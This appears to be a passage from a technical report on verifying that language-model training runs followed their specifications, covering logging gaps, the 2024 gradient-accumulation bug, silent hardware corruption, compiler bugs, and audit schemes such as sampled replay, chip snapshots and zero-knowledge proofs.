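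Repairing a run as it continues can save much more work, but the repair may fail. The Marin team tried two other repairs from step 80,000 before it ended the run's loss spikes with QK-Norm. It first rebuilt the optimizer's state, which helped for a few thousand steps before the spikes returned. It then switched to a different optimizer, Muon, but the loss eventually rose. The team discarded both attempts and added QK-Norm to the weights from step 80,000 instead of restarting. This saved 2.68 trillion tokens of training, about 42% of the final total. But it also changed the model's architecture partway through, so the run would break a clause requiring the original architecture throughout.

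Sometimes a team can reasonably continue without a repair. Mellum 2's training data contained identical chunks from some very long documents. The preparation software had sorted the data in a way that grouped these chunks together, and the loss dipped 16 times in each training phase. The developers found that the dips were small and isolated and had no measurable effect on training. Removing the duplicates would have been difficult, so the developers left them in. They checked whether training was stable, but not whether the model had memorized the repeated text.

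### Recording an accepted departure

If a team accepts a departure, it should record the decision so that later reviewers can judge it. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026), a study of training that limits what a model can reveal about any single prompt, gives a good example. In one run, the verifier, the program that checks answers during training, tripped more than the five times allowed. The researchers raised the limit to ten, resumed from update 45 and repeated updates 46 to 50.

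The paper lists when the limit was changed and notes that the 100 updates required 105 calculations. It also discloses that the limit was changed after the private data had triggered the alarm. The timing matters because people can make almost any run pass by changing the limits after seeing the results.

The next table gives a possible record for the invented run, in which a mistake switched off weight decay for 1,200 steps.

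| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clause | Weight decay is 0.1, except on the embeddings |
| Departure | A restart command set weight decay to zero |
| Affected steps | 3,000,001 to 3,001,200 |
| Evidence | The restart command and the values the optimizer used |
| Affected checkpoints | All those saved after step 3,000,000 |
| Estimated effect | The missing decay left weights up to 2.4% too large at first |
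| Alternative | Rolling back from step 4,000,000 would take 2.6 days |
| Decision | Continue, with the names of those who decided, the date and the results they had seen |
| Prevention | The program compares the optimizer's settings with the specification after every restart |

The estimate supports continuing because weight decay also shrinks the excess, leaving almost none after a million steps. However, the estimate leaves out any effect on the gradients. To measure that effect, the team could repeat the 1,200 steps with the correct decay, continue for another 50,000, and compare the loss with the original log, which would take a little over three hours.

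The record should also list the explanations the team ruled out, with the evidence against each. *No Second Run* kept such a list so that its agents and engineers wouldn't investigate the same explanation again when a similar alarm appeared.

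## Why a log can look normal when the specification was broken

A log without alarms may come from a run that followed its specification, or from one that departed from it in ways the log could not show. The table lists seven reasons a departure can stay hidden.

| Why the log looks normal | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The program never recorded the quantity | The log holds rewards but not the text that each grader received | Before launch, decide which record would reveal a breach of each clause |
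| An average hides the change | Wrong documents replace a third of the mathematics but barely move the total loss | Record the value separately for each source, layer or rank |
| The program records too rarely | A fault lasts 3 steps, and the program records every 1,000 | Keep counts and extreme values between records |
| The log repeats the intention | The program copies the learning rate from the settings file | Read the value where the program uses it |
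| The log shares the program's error | The program calculates the loss wrongly, then trains on that number and logs it | Calculate the value again with separate code |
| Nobody read the record | BLOOM-176B's checkpoints held conflicting copies of weights for ten days | Automate the comparison and make one person responsible for its alarms |
| The specification is silent | SmolLM3's settings contained one random seed, and the program used it on every rank | Write down the assumptions behind the settings |

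How often to record a value depends on how long a fault stays visible in it. Copies of the weights that have drifted apart usually stay different, so comparing them every 1,000 steps is enough. A spike in the gradient norm may last only three steps, and recording the norm every 1,000 steps has a 0.3% chance of catching it. To catch such short faults, the program can store the largest gradient norm since the last record and count the steps at which the learning rate differed from the schedule.

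A team can test whether anyone reads its logs by deliberately violating one clause of the specification in a short trial run, without telling the people who watch the logs. If nobody reports the fault, the team can find out whether it was missing from the logs or people overlooked it.

A missing clause is harder to find than a broken one, because a run can't violate a clause that doesn't exist. One way to find missing clauses is to ask an engineer who hasn't worked on the run to write a program that follows the specification. Any choice the engineer has to guess, such as how to set the starting weights on each rank, probably needs a clause.

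### The gradient-accumulation error of 2024

In October 2024, Hugging Face corrected an error in how Transformers, its widely used library for training language models, accumulated gradients over mini-batches. Gradient accumulation should give the same result as processing the whole batch at once. *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) explains that the library averaged the loss within each mini-batch and then averaged those averages, which is correct only if all the mini-batches contain the same number of tokens, not counting padding.

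Suppose one mini-batch has 10 tokens with a mean loss of 4, and another has 90 tokens with a mean loss of 2:

average over all tokens = (10 × 4 + 90 × 2) / 100 = 2.2

average of the two averages = (4 + 2) / 2 = 3.0

The gradient is wrong too. Each token should have a weight of 1/100, but the faulty program gives each token a weight of 1/20 in the short mini-batch and 1/180 in the long one, so a token in the short mini-batch counts nine times as much as one in the long mini-batch. The program trains on the loss of 3.0 and writes the same number to the log, so the log accurately records what the program did. When Hugging Face announced the correction, it promised that the proper loss would be both "reported and utilized".

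The error had been public for years. According to *Bugs in LLM Training* (Daniel and Michael, 2024), a developer named Zhaofeng discovered it in 2021, and Benjamin Marie found it again in October 2024. Daniel and Michael, who make the training software Unsloth, then reported it to Hugging Face. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Gradient accumulation averages over gradient*, a user asked whether the averaging was wrong, and someone replied that it was the natural extension of a loss that already averages over the batch.

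The difference could also be mistaken for rounding error, because splitting a batch changes the order of additions. In *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*, muellerzr (2024), a member of the Transformers team, trained a small model with batches of 8 and again with pairs of mini-batches of 4. The two loss curves were close but not identical.

Daniel and Michael tested the rounding explanation by removing the division from the loss, so that the program summed the losses instead of averaging them. The curves for different mini-batch sizes then matched, which suggested that the division had caused the earlier mismatch. They also compared the trained weights with those from full batches. They attributed a difference of 0.0068 to rounding, but the faulty method produced differences of 0.0196 to 0.0286, which grew with the number of mini-batches.

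Two of their claims are too broad. They say they have proved that the faulty method always makes the loss too high, but their proof assumes that short and long texts have the same total loss, which means short texts have a higher loss per token. If the 10 tokens in the example had a mean loss of 1 instead of 4, the correct average would be 1.9 and the faulty one 1.5, so the log would show a loss that is too low.

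Many pretraining programs cut text into sequences of equal length, and then the two ways of averaging give the same result. The error would therefore not affect the invented 3-billion-parameter run, and their claim that it harms everyone's pretraining is too broad. The error matters most when a model trains on texts of different lengths, such as conversations.

The corrected program first counts the tokens in all the mini-batches of a step, then divides each sum of losses by that total. In the example, this gives 40/100 + 180/100 = 2.2. This change made muellerzr's two curves agree to about five decimal places. When training runs on several GPUs, each GPU counts only its own tokens, so the GPUs must also exchange counts to get the total, which takes time. muellerzr found that without this exchange, the results were much closer than before but still not exact.

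The correction may not have worked smoothly for everyone. In the forum thread *Bug in gradient accumulation training_step in huggingface Trainer?*, a single user of version 4.46.1 reported a much larger loss with gradient accumulation than without it.

Some of the usual tests would miss this error. A reference run with the same library would contain it too. Another test duplicates a batch and raises an alarm if the loss doubles, but repeating the same mini-batches leaves the faulty average at 3.0. A better test is to split one batch of texts of unequal length in several ways and check that the loss and gradient stay the same. The program can also log the sum of losses and the number of tokens for each mini-batch during the run. Here the first mini-batch has a summed loss of 40 over 10 tokens, and the second has 180 over 90. A separate checker can divide the total loss of 220 by the 100 tokens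 to get 2.2, and flag the mismatch with the logged 3.0.

An affected run violated its specification if the specification required the average loss over all tokens in a batch, but a specification of only "cross-entropy loss with a batch size of 32" is too vague to determine whether the run complied. Hugging Face described the old calculation as a default that users were expected to replace when it didn't suit their task.

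Sometimes two numbers in a log contradict each other and reveal an error. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, examined 1,168 bug reports for Keras, a machine-learning library, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. In one case, a model reached 100% accuracy and a loss of zero, but after the user saved and reloaded it, the accuracy was 50% and the loss was still zero. A loss of zero means the model gives every correct answer a probability of almost 1, so the accuracy should have been 100%. Tambon and colleagues attribute the bug to changed weights, but the unchanged loss suggests the accuracy calculation was wrong.

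### Silent data corruption

Hardware can also produce wrong numbers that the program then uses and logs. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) lists three main causes of lasting hardware faults: manufacturing defects that tests missed, weak parts that fail early in use, and wear. Some faulty chips give wrong results only at certain temperatures or voltages, or for certain inputs. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* explains that error-correcting codes protect data in memory but can't detect a mistake in the calculation.

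The damage depends on which bit is wrong. In BF16, flipping the lowest bit of the number 1 gives about 1.008, while flipping the highest bit of its exponent gives infinity. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* reports experiments in which only flips in the exponent measurably affected the model.

Large training runs regularly encounter silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) cites published figures from Meta and Google. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs, which *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) puts at 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

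If all of Meta's GPUs ran for the full 54 days, six events works out to one per 144,000 GPU-days. The invented run uses 400 GPUs for 13 days, or 5,200 GPU-days, so at that rate it would have about a 3.5% chance of at least one event. The true chance could be higher because Meta could count only the faults it noticed.

### What corruption does to gradients, weights and loss

Most studies insert artificial faults, but Ma and colleagues used 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They trained the same models on these machines and on healthy ones, with software that kept the order of operations fixed. This made healthy machines give identical results, so any difference came from the hardware.

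In a single step, the error in the faulty machines' gradient was at most 5.1% of the correct gradient's norm. Over longer training, their loss was almost identical to that of the healthy machines, but the two sets of weights steadily moved apart. One faulty machine showed no difference for the first 450 steps, and then its weights quickly began to drift.

This drift is a poor measure of harm. The weights moved apart at similar rates on most of the faulty machines, although some made errors far more often than others. A small error may be enough to send training along a different path, and the weights then keep diverging even if the hardware makes few further errors. When Ma and colleagues trained an existing model to answer questions, most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. Their answers differed from the healthy model's no more than those of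 a model trained on the same data in a different order.

In one severe exception, the loss on one machine spiked near the end of training on a set of reading questions, and the finished model scored zero. The model from the healthy machine scored 91%.

Tyagi and colleagues tested a much larger number of faults. They simulated defects in the circuits of an H100 GPU, recorded the resulting error patterns and inserted them into 7,664 complete training runs of two small GPT-2 models. Depending on the model and number format, 57% to 76% of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1% of the healthy value. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this means a difference of about 0.01 in the loss. The researchers distinguished four patterns:

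| Pattern | Invalid numbers (NaN) in the loss | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Spike and recover | Occasional | Brief spikes, then back to normal |
| Spike and degrade | Frequent | Rises and stays high |
| Silent degradation | None | Settles above the healthy curve |
| Gradual drift | None | Looks like the healthy curve |

Many programs skip an update if the loss is not a valid number. This check prevented many failures in the experiments, but it can't catch a wrong value that is still a valid number. Models with gradual drift scored lower on two language tests, although their loss looked normal. Ma and colleagues found that changing only the data order can alter a model's answers, so ordinary variation might explain some of this drop.

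Averaging can also hide corruption. With data parallelism on 16 GPUs, averaging the gradients divides an error in one GPU's gradient by 16. Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the gradients of the weights did little damage, partly for this reason. Errors in a layer's outputs, or in the gradients passed between layers, did more damage because they affect later calculations on the same GPU before any averaging.

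Researchers disagree about which calculations most need protection. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* found that the forward pass was fairly robust and that nearly all the lasting harm came from faults in the backward pass. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that some forward-pass faults also had lasting effects, specifically those in the part of the attention layers that calculates how strongly tokens relate to one another.

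Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* flipped selected bits in matrix multiplications on a single GPU, while Tyagi and colleagues corrupted groups of numbers on one GPU out of 16. Xia and colleagues propose protections for the forward and backward passes and report that these made training 1.65% to 6.76% slower.

### Replaying a step and comparing machines

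*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* proposes repeating any step in which the size of the weight update suddenly changes, and tests this on a model with 1.3 billion weights. Inserted faults raised the final loss from 3.26 to 3.34. Repeating the flagged steps brought it back to 3.26, and looking for them took about 1% of the training time.

The experiment was an easier test than real use would be, because the researchers switched the faults off during each repeat. A chip with a permanent defect may give the same wrong result twice, so it is safer to repeat the step on another machine. The method also repeats only steps that look suspicious, so a fault that causes gradual drift may never trigger a repeat.

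Machines can be compared continuously, without waiting for a suspicious value. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a spare copy of the model that repeats the work of a different data-parallel group at each step and compares the gradients. The invented run has 100 groups, so the spare copy would need 1% more GPUs and could check each group once every 100 steps.

Suppose one group makes an error in 1% of its steps. The chance that it makes an error while the spare group is checking it is 1 in 10,000 per step. The spare group would take about 10,000 steps, or 38 minutes, to detect the fault, and by then the faulty group would have made about 100 wrong contributions. If the group instead makes one error per million steps, it will make about five during the run, and the chance of catching any of them is about 5%.

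The comparison requires a fixed order of operations. Google's first Gemini report describes combining exact replay with tests on idle and standby machines. Testing machines only before launch isn't enough, because some of the faulty machines in Ma and colleagues' study passed their tests at first and began to fail after use in training.

Another method, which takes less computation, is to add checksums to matrix multiplications. The program calculates the sum of each column of the result in two ways, and a mismatch reveals an error. When Ma and colleagues tried this on their faulty machines, it didn't detect corruption reliably. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption* suggests that the errors may have occurred outside the matrix calculations.

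### Compiler errors and recording that changes the run

Even when the hardware works, the program that runs can differ from the code people wrote. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* analyzes 116 confirmed bugs in torch.compile that made compiled programs give wrong results without an error message. Over one year, such bugs accounted for 57 of the 138 compiler problems PyTorch's developers marked high priority. One of them prevented OLMo, an openly published language model, from converging during training.

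Some of these bugs can make the recorded settings misleading. In one case, the compiler treated the command that sets the random seed as unnecessary and removed it. The source code and settings file would still have shown the seed, but the compiled program never set it.

A test of a single step can also miss a compiler bug. One small program was supposed to return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on successive calls, but the compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5. The compiler had reused an old version of the program after its internal state changed. The first four results were correct, so only a test of at least five calls could reveal the fault.

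The researchers tried five existing test tools on 77 of these bugs. Together the tools found 26, but none of the 15 bugs in how the compiler captures a program's structure or reuses compiled versions. The researchers then built their own tool from the patterns they had seen, and it found 23 new bugs, all of which PyTorch's developers confirmed.

Tools that trace a run in detail often can't record the operations inside compiled code, so a team may switch off the compiler while recording. The trace would then describe a different program from the one that trains the model. If the compiler introduces an error, the real run will contain it, but every operation in the trace could still be correct.

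A trace can also be incomplete when the compiler is left on. In another bug, a user had programmed PyTorch to replace each addition with a multiplication, but the compiled program didn't make the replacement. For an input of 3, it returned 3 + 3 = 6 instead of 3 × 3 = 9. Monitoring tools can use the same mechanism to intercept operations, so a bug like this could leave gaps in their records.

Recording can also change how often hardware makes errors. When Ma and colleagues compared results after each part of every layer, one faulty machine rarely made errors over 4,000 steps. When they compared gradients only once per step, the same machine's gradients were wrong at every step. They think the frequent comparisons kept the chips less busy and so made errors less likely. But the two experiments used models of different depths, so how often they compared results may not explain the whole difference.

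To find out whether recording changes the program, a team can start three short runs from the same checkpoint, with the same data and a fixed order of operations:

- **Compiled, without extra recording:** This is the program that will train the model.
- **Compiled, with the planned recording:** Its weights should match those of the first run exactly. A difference suggests that recording changes the calculation.
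- **Uncompiled, with a full trace:** Its results should match those of the first run to within a measured rounding error. A larger difference points to a possible compiler bug.

The team should compare the runs after several steps as well as after one, because some bugs appear only later, like the one on the fifth call. During the full run, the program can leave the compiler on and record what enters and leaves the compiled code, such as a hash of each batch, the loss, and the weights before and after selected updates.

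## Checking a run when the verifier does not trust the log

So far, the people checking the log have mostly worked for the company that produced it, and they have mainly looked for mistakes. An auditor, a customer or a treaty partner must also consider that the developer may be hiding something. Suppose a regulator asks the company with the invented 3-billion-parameter run to prove that no test questions entered training. A clean log is convincing only if it is authentic, meaning nobody has changed it since the run, and complete, meaning it covers every step and every run the rule applies to. Its numbers must also come from the computation that produced the model.

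### Why an unaltered log can still be false

The company can protect its log against later changes by publishing a hash of each record as soon as the program writes it. To avoid publishing millions of hashes, the company can combine them in a Merkle tree. The program hashes the records, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For 1,000 checkpoints, the company publishes only the root. It can later prove that a checkpoint was among them by revealing that checkpoint and about ten hashes from the tree.

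The root proves that the record existed at the time and hasn't changed since, but it doesn't prove that the record was true when the program wrote it. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested whether reported statistics could expose a false record. They trained networks with up to 500,000 weights, and in some runs they skipped part of the training but submitted a log that covered all of it. Three detectors examined the gradient and weight statistics for every step. Given one false log and one honest log chosen at random, each detector rated the false one as more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

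Repeating parts of the training worked much better. With ten short segments per run, this check rejected every run in which half the training was missing. When only a tenth was missing, it still accepted between 31% and 49% of the runs, depending on the type of network.

### From proof-of-learning to training transcripts

*Proof-of-Learning* (2021) introduced this kind of check to settle disputes over who owns a model, since only the party that trained it should have a full record of the training. The record contains checkpoints of the model saved during training, the data points used to reach each checkpoint, signatures of those data points, and training details such as the settings and the optimizer. The verifier repeats the training between some pairs of neighboring checkpoints, which ideally takes less computation than the original training. Published work has since found that early schemes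 of this kind are vulnerable to forged records.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) adapts the idea to checking compliance with rules on large training runs. This is harder than checking ownership because a developer who broke a rule knows the model's true history and might be willing to spend more than the original cost of training to conceal it. Shavit therefore treats a provably secure method as an open problem and describes the system that could be built around one.

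### Shavit's proposal, step by step

**The chips record snapshots.** At random times that the developer can't predict, a chip's firmware (its built-in software) briefly stops the chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in the chip's memory to ordinary storage. The firmware also saves a hash of the copy in a location that only it can write to. In Shavit's calculations, each chip takes a snapshot once every ten days on average, so the 400 GPUs in the hypothetical 13-day run would record about 520 snapshots.

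**The developer commits to a training transcript.** It keeps everything needed to repeat the training, along with regular checkpoints. Before training starts, the chips can log a hash of the settings and data. The hash shows that the developer chose them before anyone knew what weights the snapshots would contain. The starting weights have to come from a known random-number generator and a short seed, so that the verifier can regenerate them.

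**The verifier inspects some of the chips.** Inspectors confirm each chip's serial number, read the stored hashes and look for physical tampering. Suppose the company owns 10,000 GPUs. A GPU that took part in the whole run has a 73% chance of holding at least one snapshot, so the chance that a randomly chosen GPU holds one is:

400/10,000 × 0.73 = 0.029

The verifier would have to inspect about 78 GPUs for a 90% chance of finding a snapshot from the run. Shavit also estimates how many inspections would be needed worldwide, assuming 10 million chips. Finding a run of 10²⁵ operations, about 55 times the size of the invented run, would take around 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

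**The verifier repeats selected stretches of training.** For each snapshot, the developer has to provide hashes of a matching transcript. A computer that both sides trust loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the snapshot and compares the resulting weights with those from the chip. This checks the transcript against what the chip computed, because the snapshot came from the hardware and not from the developer's log.

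**The verifier compares the transcript with the rules.** Rules can limit the total computation, the kinds of data, the share of steps that use reinforcement learning, or the finished model's score on a test. In the invented example, a program would search the transcript's documents for test questions.

Much of this system doesn't exist yet. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of on-chip weight logging as medium and estimates that it will take one to five years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that methods for proving how a model was trained are still in research and development. It lists physical inspection and monitoring of power use among the methods governments could use now.

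### What repeating a sample can find

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier repeats a random sample. Suppose the verifier divides the invented run into 1,000 segments, of which 10 departed from the specification, and repeats 100. The sample misses the departure only if all 10 segments are among the 900 that the verifier didn't repeat:

900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991 = 0.35

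If a run is divided into 1,000 segments and 10 of them departed from the specification, a verifier that repeats 100 segments chosen at random has about a 65% chance of finding at least one of the 10, using about a tenth of the original computation. A 95% chance would require repeating 258 segments, or about a quarter of the computation. If only one segment departed, repeating 100 would give a 10% chance of finding it.

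As with sampled episodes, the number of segments the verifier needs to rerun depends mainly on the share that departed from the specification, so using shorter segments can greatly reduce the computation needed. If the run is divided into 100,000 segments of 50 steps each and 1% are affected, rerunning about 300 randomly chosen segments gives a 95% chance of including at least one affected segment and takes 0.3% of the run's computation. But the company would have to keep 100,000 checkpoints of about 36 gigabytes each, including the optimizer's averages. They would fill 3.6 petabytes, compared with 36 terabytes for 1,000 checkpoints.

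Shorter segments don't help if the departure is short. If only 10 of the 100,000 segments departed, a sample of 300 would have about a 3% chance of including one. For a departure within a single segment, the chance of finding it equals the share of the run that the verifier repeats.

The developer must commit to the checkpoints before learning which ones the verifier will choose. In *OVIG* (2026), for example, the developer posts the roots of Merkle trees after training, and the protocol then draws the segments. Nguyen and colleagues reduced storage by a factor of 5 to 17 by committing to one epoch at a time, drawing segments from it and deleting the rest. They suggest selecting every segment independently with the same probability, so that the developer cannot use the choices in one epoch to predict those in later epochs.

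### Cheaper tests and continuous records

A verifier can also run a less expensive test on every segment. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, found that language models briefly memorize what they have just learned. They measured this as:

memorization = average loss on held-out text − loss on the training document

Suppose the held-out loss is 3.00 at two neighboring checkpoints, while the loss on a document falls from 2.95 to 2.85. Memorization, the held-out loss minus the document's loss, has risen from 0.05 to 0.15, which suggests that the developer trained the model on the document between the two checkpoints. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, memorization of each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint right after it. This peak is missing for data that the developer claims to have used but did not.

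Testing 1% of the data took about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. However, the test can't reveal extra documents that the developer didn't list, because the verifier doesn't have them. Repeating a segment of the training can reveal them. When Choi and colleagues added 5% undeclared computer code to one segment, the resulting weights differed from those of the repeated run by more than ordinary variation could explain.

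Choi and colleagues also proposed calculating the random seed from hashes of all the training data. Changing a single character in one document would change both the starting weights and the order of the data, so the developer can't edit the list afterward without being detected. This requires the data to exist before training, so they exclude reinforcement learning. Shavit also sees no obvious way to commit to reinforcement learning data in advance.

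*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks individual updates while the model trains. For every update, the software records fingerprints of the data and of the weights and optimizer state before and after. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so removing or changing a record breaks the chain. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates on the developer's machines right after they run, so nobody has to store a checkpoint for every step.

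If n updates departed from the specification, the verifier's chance of repeating at least one of them is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The chance is 95% if 300 of the invented run's 5 million updates departed, but only 1% if a single update did. In Liu and Sharma's experiments, detection rates closely matched their theory.

The software runs on machines that the developer controls, so the verifier needs a reason to trust it. In the practical version, a small protected program signs the records, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer can't alter or imitate this program. If they are wrong, a valid signature proves little about the records.

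| Work | Largest model tested | What the verifier needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 1 billion weights for memorization, 124 million for the full set of tests | Data, code, checkpoints and suitable hardware | 1.3% of training, plus any repeated segments |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 0.5 million weights | Committed checkpoints and a training run of its own | 1.5 to 2.3 times one full training run |
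| Liu and Sharma | 2 billion weights, on two GPUs | Trust in the protected program | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory for the developer |

The verifier's own training run, which provides reference statistics and a tolerance for the repeated segments, takes most of the computing time in Nguyen and colleagues' system. Repeating the ten segments took less than 1.5 seconds. Repeating segments worked as well without the statistical tests as with them, so a practical system might need only a few repeated segments to set its tolerance. All of these experiments are far smaller than the largest training runs, and in each case the people who designed the method also tested it.

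### Results that differ between machines

Starting each segment from a saved checkpoint keeps rounding differences between machines from building up over the whole run, but the verifier still needs a tolerance. Nguyen and colleagues measure:

error = distance between repeated and reported end weights / distance from start to repeated end

If the repeated training moves the weights a distance of 5 and ends 0.1 away from the reported result, the error is 0.1/5, or 0.02. The tolerance is ten times the largest error in honest repeats of the verifier's own run.

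For one kind of image classifier, whose GPU calculations weren't exactly repeatable, the tolerance varied from 0.05 to 0.84. One false run passed even though the verifier checked a segment whose last 15 of 50 steps had never taken place, because the error of 0.58 was below the tolerance of 0.65. The check also rejected about 3% of honest runs of this type. Software that fixes the order of additions would allow a much tighter tolerance.

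The verifier also needs hardware similar to the developer's, which may be rare or too expensive. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to repeat a suspicious segment and save checkpoints more often. A segment of 5,000 steps could be split into 100 pieces of 50 steps, and the verifier would repeat only a few of them. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes repeating the work on several different trusted machines, which also protects against a fault or hidden weakness in any one of them.

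### Keeping the data and weights confidential

A transcript contains much of what a developer wants to protect. An auditor under contract may be allowed to see it, but a rival government probably won't be. In Shavit's proposal, the verifier receives only hashes of the files, and the developer loads the files themselves into the trusted computer, which has no connection to the outside world. The computer confirms that the files match the hashes, repeats the selected segments of training, applies the rules and reports whether the run passed. The verifier has to trust the computer's calculations, and the developer has to trust that it won't leak or keep the files.

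A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to share the files. It proves mathematically that a calculation followed stated rules, without revealing the private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes one for training a small addition to an existing model. The proof would fail if someone skipped an update, changed a setting or used more of a type of data than the limit allowed. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), such proofs hide the data and the model but not the training procedure, which is often a trade secret too.

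The main difficulty is the time required. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, each update of the invented run would take up to five minutes instead of 0.225 seconds, and the whole run would take almost 50 years. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang nevertheless argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) that the approach can work for the largest models.

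Some proofs take less computation because they cover less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes a proof that a checkpoint reaches a claimed result on inputs an auditor chooses. The computation it requires doesn't depend on the number of training steps, but it tests only how well the model performs and doesn't show that the run followed its specification. Another type proves that the program clipped gradients and added the declared noise at every step, which shows that the run followed one particular clause of the specification.

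### Runs that nobody declared

Even a perfect transcript covers only one run, so the verifier should first check that this run produced the model in question. Each segment must start from the weights that the previous one ended with, and the final weights must match the model that the customer received. The verifier can check both by comparing hashes, and a mismatch in the final weights would reveal any later training that changed them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes a broader rule under which every model in large-scale use must have a declared training history.

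To find undisclosed models, the verifier has to know where the chips are. Shavit proposes an international register to track each chip from the factory to its owner. In 2023, fewer than two dozen factories could make sufficiently advanced chips, so counting new chips looked feasible. But companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of older chips, many without the necessary security features. Some chips would also be exempt, such as those used for scientific work other than AI. The verifier could therefore rule out forbidden training only on monitored chips.

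Later proposals still leave some hardware out. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) covers specialized AI chips but not consumer GPUs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers developers who do forbidden research on hidden chips and then use monitored chips for large-scale training. Reviewing the declared run might still reveal the new methods.

At a known data center, a verifier can look for undeclared work in the network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that hashes everything entering or leaving the building. The verifier can later choose a hash, ask for the original data and have a secure facility check whether it fits the declared work. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one. The device is still only a design.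 It is meant to stop the results of a secret calculation from leaving the building unnoticed, but it doesn't prevent the calculation itself, and it works only if someone also guards against hidden connections.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* instead tries to show, without revealing what the machines were doing, that no large-scale training took place. It relies on a property that ordinary use of a model is said to have and large-scale training is said to lack.

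Neither approach helps with a data center that the verifier doesn't know about. The invented run needs about 5,200 GPU-days, so 50 unregistered GPUs of the same kind could finish it in about three and a half months if they had adequate memory and connections.
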